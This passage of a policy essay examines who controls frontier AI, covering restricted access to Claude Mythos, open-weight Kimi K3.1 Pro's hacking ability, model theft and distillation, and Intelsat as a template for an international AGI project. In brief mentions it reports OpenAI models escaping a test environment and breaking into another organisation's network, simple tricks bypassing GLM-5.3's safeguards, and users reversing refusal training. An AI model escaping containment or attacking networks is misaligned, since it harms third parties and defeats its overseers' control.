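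The head start may also be too short. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, but Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Two companies have already found such weaknesses separately, so others may do so before Britain's deadline. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, which reduces the risk.

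Giving the findings to one government first creates a conflict of interest when that government's codebreakers could use them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited these weaknesses, but other countries cannot check. A multinational body could set rules in advance on which members to warn and how soon, but it would have to trust every member it warned to keep the findings secret.

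### Company control against the five tests

Mythos was powerful enough to change how the United States behaved. The government applied export controls to it in a new way, and the later cryptographic findings led the NSA to tell operators of its most sensitive networks to hurry. These events probably did not improve international stability. Rivals saw that American companies could find weaknesses in widely used security systems and share them privately with Washington, which gives them a reason to build similar models.

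It was clear in practice who had authority, but that authority was poorly accepted. Anthropic chose the partners until the Commerce Department overruled it. In August, American senators used the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) to criticise the department's process and lack of transparency. Foreign partners could also complain, but they had no vote on the decision.

Containment was the strongest part of the arrangement. Partners could use the model without having its weights, and Anthropic could vet the partners and watch for misuse. But the release of Fable made containment depend more on safeguards, and restricting Mythos could not stop OpenAI from developing similar abilities. A model can also cause harm without anyone stealing it. The senators' letter cites a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organisation's network.

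Access was valuable but easy to withdraw. Partners could use a model they could not have built to repair thousands of flaws, and they kept the repairs when access ended. But they could not count on having the model the following week.

The United States cut off every foreign user of Mythos by giving Anthropic an order, without having to send police to seize a data centre. It did not take the model for its own use, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic at the time. A Collaborative that ran its models on American soil would face the same danger.

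### Speed, trust and dependence

The best argument for control by a company and one government is speed. Anthropic had about 50 organisations using Mythos in April, and they had found thousands of serious software flaws by late May. NATO's members spent four years discussing a shared nuclear fleet without building a ship. With rivals only months behind, a committee that spent a year choosing partners would have wasted most of the head start.

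Restricted access also requires trusting fewer people than a joint venture like Urenco does. Countries outside the arrangement still gain something, because anyone can install a repaired version of Firefox. But a repaired browser doesn't fix a ministry's own ageing software. The ministry needs someone to examine that code, and the best tool for doing so may be in a country that refuses to share it.

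The arrangement also leaves the decisions to developers and a government with their own interests. In September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to please customers and investors. The US government wants to preserve an American lead. Neither the developers nor the government is accountable to a foreign hospital or power company that loses access, and countries without a frontier developer have few alternatives.

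Unpredictable restrictions may encourage proliferation. The senators warned that such restrictions increase the incentive to adopt open-weight models from China. Iran similarly concluded from Eurodif that it could not rely on foreign suppliers. But a country that loses access to an American model can download a substitute the same day, which may be weaker but which no foreign government can switch off.

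The need for speed justifies letting Anthropic start without a committee, but it is a weaker reason for leaving all later decisions to the company and the US government. While partners were using the model, governments could have negotiated who would qualify for access, how much notice they would get before a cut-off, and who would be told about dangerous findings. The order arrived on Friday 12 June, and Anthropic turned off both models that night.

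## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the spread of AI capability

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a general-purpose AI model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 23 October 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the two models do about equally well in simulated attacks on computer networks. The US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 in June, so a foreign government that lost access then could download a comparable model less than five months later.

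### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in the summer. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it used far more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4.

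The extra training also made the model better at hacking, which Moonshot had not intended. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. On the same test, Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent, and V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot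 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the model kept about five sixths of its improvement over K3. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On this test, the full version would have beaten DeepSeek's model, and the trimmed version did not. The aim is sensible, but it doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who downloads DeepSeek's model instead. The figures also come from Moonshot's own test.

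*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports AISI's tests of a different skill, attacking a whole network step by step. Starting inside a small simulated company network, K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. When the models started from outside, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither could break into the hardest network, which had no known weakness, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models could. The networks had no human defenders, and with so few attempts AISI could not rule out modest differences between the models. But K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack from outside cost about $42.

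### Could users put the hacking skill back?

Developers can make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Adding the missing knowledge is harder. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained small models from scratch without text related to biological weapons. The models still resisted relearning the subject after 300 million tokens of such text, although they could use the information when a user included it in the prompt.

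Moonshot's removal is probably less durable. Moonshot did not train K3.1 Pro from scratch, so the model retains whatever security knowledge Kimi K3 had. It also kept its coding ability, which is much of what finding and exploiting flaws requires. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The same base model scored 90.5 per cent when its training included the missing material.

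Companies already retrain open-weight models to add skills. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on an earlier Kimi model. Retraining K3.1 Pro would be expensive, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs many chips even to run. The expense would stop most individual criminals, but a government or a rich company could probably restore what was removed, though nobody needs to do so to get a capable hacking model.

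### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it with an index that combines several tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

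The lag on any single day depends heavily on how recent the latest releases are, so an average is more useful for planning. The research group Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three for 2023 to 2025. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up when the closed one was not significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

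Hacking ability has followed a similar course. In July AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave an estimate at the upper end of that range. K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5.

These estimates probably understate how far open-weight models lag. Epoch notes that such models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Leading laboratories also hold back some of their best models, so outsiders cannot include them in comparisons. Open-weight models are therefore roughly three to seven months behind the models anyone can buy, and further behind the best models in existence by an unknown amount.

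### Theft, and five levels of security

A rival can catch up by stealing the weights. There is no well-documented public case of this happening to a frontier model, but that is weak reassurance because a victim may never notice.

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues proposed five security levels. Each names the attackers that a laboratory should be able to stop:

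| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a limited, opportunistic effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged level 5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues try to work out what level 5 requires.

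Laboratories have been vague about which of RAND's security levels they meet. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That falls short of RAND's level 4 and part of level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but a recommendation doesn't show that the company meets them.

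If a multinational body kept copies of a model's weights in several countries, they would be easier to steal, though splitting the weights among members might reduce the danger. A body with a single site might be safer than a company, because its members' security agencies could help defend it. But those agencies also spy on each other, and each would have to reveal some of its methods to the rest.

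### Copying a model through its answers

Distilling a model does not require breaking into its developer's systems. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and it attributed over 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable.

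The Decoder sees some support for this in K3's uneven results. K3 came close to the leading American models on popular tests but was much weaker at hacking. In a test published by NIST, the American standards agency, it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Copying Fable's answers would do little to improve a model's hacking, because Fable's safeguards block many of the relevant answers. But a model trained on ordinary code, without any copying, might have the same weakness, so the pattern is weak evidence of copying. Distillation also cannot easily explain the jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro if Moonshot's account of its own reinforcement learning is right.

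Whether a Collaborative would make distillation worse depends on who can already use its model. If the body bought access to a publicly sold model, its members would add a few users to the many who could already copy it. If the model were reserved for members, every answer could give a rival information that was not available before. The body would have to watch for copying by governments, which can hide their queries among those of hospitals and universities and could treat an accusation as a diplomatic insult.

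### Staff, papers and scientific cooperation

People carry methods from one developer to another, sometimes illegally. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China. Most transfers are lawful and leave no court record, as when an engineer changes jobs and remembers which experiments failed.

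Developers also give away their methods. According to The Decoder, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to train and run large models. Moonshot claims that K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power. If that is even roughly true, rivals that read the report, including those in the United States, can save a good deal of money.

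A joint laboratory would widen this channel more than any other, because its scientists would eventually go home with what they had learned, as Abdul Qadeer Khan did with Urenco's designs. The body could keep visitors away from the most sensitive work, but a member that sees only the harmless parts may question why it should fund the laboratory.

Cooperation on testing reveals less about how to build powerful AI. AISI and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3 together, and each could learn what the model could do without learning how to build a better one. Safety findings can still help developers who want the dangerous capabilities they describe. When Moonshot explained which training material had made its model better at hacking, regulators learned what to ask other companies to remove, but anyone who wanted a model with that skill also learned what to add. A Collaborative would need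 to review its safety papers for this risk, and it would sometimes have to publish the size of a danger without revealing its cause.

### Building it independently

A country that steals and copies nothing can still catch up, because training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing power over time. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150 on Epoch's index of general ability. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148, a difference well within the margin of error, and Epoch estimates that it took about one eleventh of the computing power to train. Epoch calls its computing figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the ratio would have to be off by a factor of about eleven for the two models to have needed the same amount. Moonshot may have gained from distillation and other people's papers as well as from its own work.

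Running a given AI capability also takes less hardware over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

A multinational body would not cause the spread of AI capability, and it could slow it slightly if members gave up their own programmes in return for access. But it could also speed up the spread, because frontier models are good at writing software and helping with research, and a member could use the shared model to build a national one. The body could forbid that, but a request for help with a training program looks much like a request for help with any other program.

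### What to do with a lead of a few months

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the lead gained by restricting Mythos Preview ended. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, that could also build complete software attacks on its own. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but the American testing agency also rated GLM-5.3 highly at hacking.

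A Collaborative could not have prevented this by guarding Mythos better, because GLM-5.3's developers did not need Mythos's weights. Secrecy can delay the spread of an ability and give defenders time, but it cannot keep that ability under lasting control while other developers are only months behind.

Defenders have less time than the lag suggests, because publishing a repair reveals the flaw it fixes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A body that used its lead to find flaws would have to coordinate repairs so that they reached users quickly, and keep the details private until then.

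The body would also have to decide much faster than its nuclear predecessors. Urenco's treaty gives the joint company four months to accept a government's research proposal, which is about as long as the average lag. The body would need a new frontier model every few months to keep any lead, so it would have to pay for a permanent development programme or a standing contract with a company that has one.

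### Why not simply publish the weights?

If control is temporary anyway, governments might prefer open models to a Collaborative. Open release solves some of a shared institution's hardest problems, because every country gets the model itself and no host can seize it from the others or switch it off. It may also calm some fears of a race, because a country without a frontier developer knows it can stay within a few months of the leaders at little cost.

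Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself, as The Next Web describes in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

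But open release leaves authority with the developer. Moonshot alone decided how much hacking ability to remove, and the governments whose networks may be harmed had no vote. If 81 per cent turns out to have been too high, Moonshot cannot weaken the model it has already released. Open release makes most sense for abilities that are already widespread, or that defenders have had time to prepare for.

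### Could the lead grow?

The claims here about timing assume that rivals will stay a few months behind, but the gap may widen. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the next advances depend on enormous training runs, Chinese developers may struggle to follow. Rivals also can't copy the answers of models that leaders keep private. And a four-month lag would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research, because the leader could improve a great deal in that time.

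The evidence so far is mixed. The average lag measured by Epoch grew by a month in 2026, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking shrank. American chip limits have not stopped Moonshot, which the White House accuses of using banned Nvidia hardware. A Collaborative should be ready for a longer lead, but it would be reckless to depend on one.

Governments could also lengthen the lag by restricting open releases. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound Moonshot anyway. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, Raschka's figures suggest that the public would rely on American models about six months behind the frontier, rather than a Chinese one about three months behind. That would give hospitals and software maintainers more time to prepare for criminals. It would do much less to reassure the United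 States about China, because Moonshot could still give the Chinese government the models it no longer published.

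## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AI

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members agreed in 1964 to fund the satellites jointly and vote in proportion to their shares, and an American company managed the system. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that a group of democracies develop advanced AI on similar terms. Leading AI companies are only a few months ahead of their rivals, and he wants the group to gain a much longer lead by pooling money and chips and banning rival projects in its members' countries.

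### Why the United States shared its satellites

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite network, a field in which the Americans were already ahead. Rose Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought tell this history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

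The government also wanted to act before AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States and planned to launch its own satellites. AT&T's system would mainly have linked North America and Europe, where the customers were, while the government wanted to reach developing countries before they turned to communism. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, which COMSAT (1978) describes as a privately owned company with a mandate to build a global system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half the shares and the public held the rest.

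The United States could have built the satellites alone. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares and had ordered its first satellite before any treaty existed. But the United States needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory and agree to reserve radio frequencies. A network that the Americans imposed on the world would also have been poor propaganda.

Within a month of the 1962 law, American officials decided to keep the United Nations out of the negotiations. They expected the Soviet Union to cause delays at the UN and developing countries to demand one vote each. They negotiated instead with the Europeans, who formed a bloc, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The parties signed an agreement in August 1964.

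### The interim terms

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member a quota that set its share of the votes, the satellites and the costs, which the members expected to total $200 million. Quotas depended on forecasts of international telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. It got 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Hadshar and MacAskill give the American share as 60.1, but the quotas add up to 100 only with 61.) COMSAT, which held the American quota and so had the most votes, also managed the system day to day.

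The United States could win an ordinary vote by itself, and nothing could pass without it. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the vote. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for the main decisions about the first satellites. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. The treaty limited later members to a combined 17 per cent, which kept the American share just above half.

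In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. The American veto bothered them less than it had bothered the allies in NATO's planned nuclear fleet, because a country that lost a vote on a satellite contract still had telephone service.

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965. The network reached every continent in 1969, after the treaty's target of late 1967 but in time to broadcast the moon landing.

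### What members learned about satellites

The treaty required contractors to disclose what they invented under Intelsat contracts, and members could use those inventions without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. The rule excluded anything to do with rockets. Hadshar and MacAskill therefore overstate members' rights when they write that members received free access to all inventions and technical information. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess satellite designs, and when bids were about equally good, the manager tried to spread contracts among member countries in proportion to their quotas.

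There is no clear evidence that the knowledge engineers gained from Intelsat produced rivals quickly, although a French or German engineer who had worked on one of its satellites presumably remembered how to build one, whatever the licence allowed. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972. France and Germany launched Symphonie, Europe's first communications satellite, in 1974, ten years after Intelsat began, and they needed an American rocket. Europe had no launcher of its own until Ariane in 1979, and the European organisation Eutelsat launched its first satellite in 1983.

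Control over rockets probably did more than licensing terms to hold rivals back. A 1965 White House directive barred US launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites, and only the Soviet Union had comparable rockets. The Americans could therefore share much of their satellite technology at little risk, because a satellite design is useless without a launch. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they are a weaker barrier, because someone with stolen model weights can run the model on chips bought years ago or rented abroad.

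### How the Americans lost their majority

Europe accepted the interim terms because the United States promised to renegotiate them. Both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Americans tried to prolong the interim period. The treaty aimed for a permanent agreement by the start of 1970 but kept the interim terms in force until one replaced them. That took until February 1973, so the United States kept its majority for three extra years.

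The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the new rules. No board member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however many votes those members held. The United States lost its veto because, although 40 per cent of the votes was enough to prevent a two-thirds majority, it needed three other board members to block a decision supported by the rest of the board. COMSAT's contract as manager would end after six years, and an assembly in which every country had one vote would advise on general policy.

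Intelsat used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. They work with simpler ground stations, so poorer countries could join. Forethought concludes that the United States gave up later influence in exchange for speed and early influence.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 set up a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small. Most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, so the country had little need for a world network. Poland did send an observer to the 1969 conference on the permanent agreement. He complained that countries unable to win Intelsat contracts "pay twice" for their underdeveloped industries, according to Intelsat's *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). China joined in 1977, the year after Taiwan withdrew.

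Under the 1973 agreement, members had to consult Intelsat before setting up separate satellite systems, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. Regional systems began to compete with it in the 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it too in 1984, and undersea fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic. With the Cold War over and prices falling, the richer members lost interest, and they privatised Intelsat in 2001.

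A small treaty body called ITSO still looks after the public purposes. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) explains that governments kept an interest in the radio frequencies the private company uses, which protects them if the company gives up or misuses the frequencies or goes bankrupt. Governments would find it harder to control a privatized AI body this way, because the company could keep a copy of any model it had to return.

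### MacAskill's plan

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tries to turn this history into a design. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and he expects the project to go on to build AI that is smarter than any human.

The proposed body would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China joins later. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

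Members would own the project in these proportions:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and he wants the project's runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Even a $1 trillion run would cost the United States $520 billion and the other eight founders a combined $150 billion, whereas Intelsat's whole initial budget was $200 million.

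The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train any model outside the project without its approval. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. MacAskill wants at least a short-term monopoly, whereas the MAGIC proposal would ban rivals permanently. He thinks a monopoly would let the developer pause for a few months at a dangerous moment, put off the most harmful uses and guard the weights more easily.

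A fixed limit on calculations would soon be out of date as training becomes more efficient. MacAskill says the project could change the limit. The project would probably have to lower it repeatedly, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they had verifiably not trained models above the limit without permission and had not attacked members. They would get restricted access to the models, 10 per cent of the profits, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of their profit share would be divided equally among them and half by population. Members would cut outside countries not in good standing out of AI-related trade. This exclusion adds a heavy penalty to the exchange of access for restraint that Ho and colleagues imagined.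 The promise about sovereignty would be hard to enforce, since the countries relying on it would have much weaker AI than the members.

The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first one, because MacAskill does not want the founders to set the rules permanently. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had achieved AGI.

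Intelsat's history supports this deadline less than any other part of the plan. The United States agreed to renegotiate in the 1960s because it expected its lead to shrink. If AI began to speed up AI research, the American lead might grow instead, and Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that the United States might then be less willing to make the trade. The draft treaty also has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. Intelsat's members missed theirs by three years with little harm, because satellites were improving slowly. But five years after AGI, the country with most of the votes might no longer need anything from the others.

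### What the votes would control

The United States could decide most matters alone with its 52 per cent of the votes. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include the choice of company, the principles the AI must follow, the release of models or their weights, and whether a country is in good standing. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries a say in a few important decisions would bring most of the benefits of an international project without slowing down daily work.

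The United States might be able to meet the two-thirds rule alone. Companies could own shares but not vote, so if they bought the entire 23 per cent on offer, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes. The American 52 per cent would be about 67.5 per cent of those, which is enough to pass the test unless the treaty capped American votes, as Intelsat's later agreement did. The remaining check would be the need for six founders, but the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits this requirement, and any later version should restore it.

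With the founders' rule in place, any four founders could stop the United States from releasing a model or changing the AI's principles. They could not force the United States to do anything, because nothing passes without American votes. Enforcing the treaty also counts as a major decision, so the United States could block a penalty against itself. Baruch wanted to deny the Soviet Union this same power in 1946. The plan therefore needs physical controls that work even if the United States ignores a vote.

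### Splitting the weights

MacAskill proposes three such controls. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, the leaders of all founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and the weights would be encrypted so that at least six of the nine founders would have to act together to unlock them. He suggests using a technique called Shamir's Secret Sharing for this last control in the footnoted version of his note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*.

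The simplest way to use it is to encrypt the weights file and split the key. Suppose any three of five members should be able to recover the key. The body turns the key into a number and draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that height. It then gives each member a different point on the parabola and destroys the original key. Three points determine a parabola, so any three members can work out where it crosses the axis. A parabola through only two of the points could cross the axis at any height, so two members together know no more about the key than an outsider. Requiring six members instead of three takes a more complicated curve but works the same way.

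This greatly reduces the danger of a leak. Suppose each of five members has a 5 per cent chance of leaking whatever it holds, and the leaks are independent. If every member has a full copy of the weights, the chance that at least one copy gets out is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If a thief needs three of the five parts, the chance is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent

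There are 10 ways to choose which three members leak and 5 ways to choose which four do. The result is about 40 times lower than the 5 per cent risk of a leak when one trusted member holds the weights, so adding members makes the secret safer here. If six of nine parts are required, the chance of a leak falls to roughly one in 870,000.

Real leaks would not be independent, though, because the members might all use the same encryption software, buy the same hardware or face the same foreign spy agency. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a single flaw exposed every part at once, the total risk in the five-member case would rise from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Adding more members would hardly reduce it. The members could lower this risk by using different suppliers and safeguards, but somebody would still have to design the common system.

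Splitting the key also gives members the power to block its use. If unlocking the weights takes three of five parts, any three members can prevent it by refusing. Under MacAskill's rule, any four of the nine could do so. The allies may want that power in case the United States tries to take the model for itself, but it would be dangerous if four governments fell out with Washington during an emergency. American negotiators would also notice at once that six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without the United States, even though they could never outvote it. The body could prevent this by making the American part essential, but that would give the United States a veto over every use of the key.

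The most serious limit is that a model has to be decrypted to run. Splitting the key protects a stored model, such as a backup or a version the members have decided not to release. A model in daily use would be decrypted inside data centres around the clock, and half the computing power would be in the United States. The company that trained the model would also have handled the weights before anyone split the key.

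In principle, the members could run different parts of the model in different countries, so that no site held all of it. But a model writes answers one word fragment at a time, and every fragment would have to pass through every site. If each of five steps between sites took a twentieth of a second, an answer of 1,000 fragments would take more than four minutes. That might be acceptable for a few sensitive tasks, but not for a service that hospitals and companies use all day.

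The switches could stop a live model in a data centre that its host had seized, but they would not retrieve a copy the host had already made. If any one founder could use them alone, they would also create a risk of wrongful shutdown. With nine founders, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly shutting the system down, the chance that at least one would do so is about 37 per cent. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, but that would leave the American half running.

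### Would the technology spread anyway?

Hadshar and MacAskill's paper on Intelsat leaves open how a similar AI body should keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. One published criticism is that a multinational project may be unable to prevent this, which could be reason enough to reject the idea. Supporters reply that the project can keep its membership small, require strong security from its contractors and from national developers, and share less than Intelsat did. They add that member countries would have less reason to build their own frontier models or publish the weights. They also think some spread would be good, because it would stop one government or company from holding all the power.

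The reply about security is sound but incomplete. A project that gave its members parts of a key but no training methods would share much less than Urenco did. But its contractors' engineers would still know how the model worked, and they could take that knowledge to other employers.

The reply about incentives applies to the wrong countries, since none of the eight smaller founders is close to leading in AI, while Chinese companies publish the open-weight models nearest the frontier. The plan can ban training above the limit only in countries that agree to it. For the rest, it relies on excluding them from AI trade and letting only members buy chips. So far, American chip controls have not kept Chinese companies from catching up. Training runs ten times larger than anyone else's might change that, but if the project sold access to its best model, rivals could train on the model's answers.

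Intelsat succeeded without the Soviet Union because its purpose was to connect telephone calls, and a second, smaller network did not interfere with that. MacAskill's project can slow down only if it has a monopoly, or at least a long lead. A rival could take away that advantage even if the project ran perfectly.

### Intelsat and the AI plan against the five tests

Intelsat's technology mattered for prestige and influence, but the armed forces had their own satellites, and no major power felt threatened by telephone links. The AI project would easily pass the capability test if members paid for training runs on the scale MacAskill wants. It is less certain that the project would reassure anyone, because China would see its main rival and eight allies trying to get decisively ahead.

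Intelsat started with rules that favoured the United States, but its authority became more acceptable over time. The AI plan depends on the same thing happening again. MacAskill concedes that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making every decision. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment could have a seat on the board, so even a founder might not get one. New Zealand could fall below that threshold if the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to their wealth.

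Intelsat's formal rules did little to contain its technology, but American control of rockets kept it contained well enough in practice. The proposed AI project would protect stored weights better than any arrangement so far, but its methods and the models it was running would be about as exposed as those at a well-guarded company.

Intelsat charged members and non-members the same rate for the same service. Non-members of the AI project could use only the models it chose to open to them, and members could vote to take away their good standing. Members would receive profits, influence over major decisions and the right to buy advanced chips, but the draft does not guarantee them use of the strongest model in a crisis. Allies would want that guarantee in writing, because Washington cut off every foreign user of Mythos 5 in June 2026.

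Seizure was hardly an issue for Intelsat, since a state that took over a ground station gained nothing without the satellites. In the AI project, the state most likely to attempt a seizure would be the United States, which would have half the data centres, probably the contractor and most of its staff. The other founders would have the other half of the computing power, the switches and their parts of the key. Those controls could help a good deal if they were in place before the model became powerful.

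### Compared with a national, a private or a UN project

MacAskill weighs his plan against three alternatives. The closest is a project run by the American government alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks of such a project. MacAskill worries that no outside government could insist on safeguards. He thinks including allies would limit the power of any one country, make a dictatorship less likely and give the project more legitimacy, and that pooled resources might increase its lead. But he also worries that a coalition would be more bureaucratic, which could let competitors catch up or lead to mistakes with dangerous AI. More countries would also mean more people to protect from spies.

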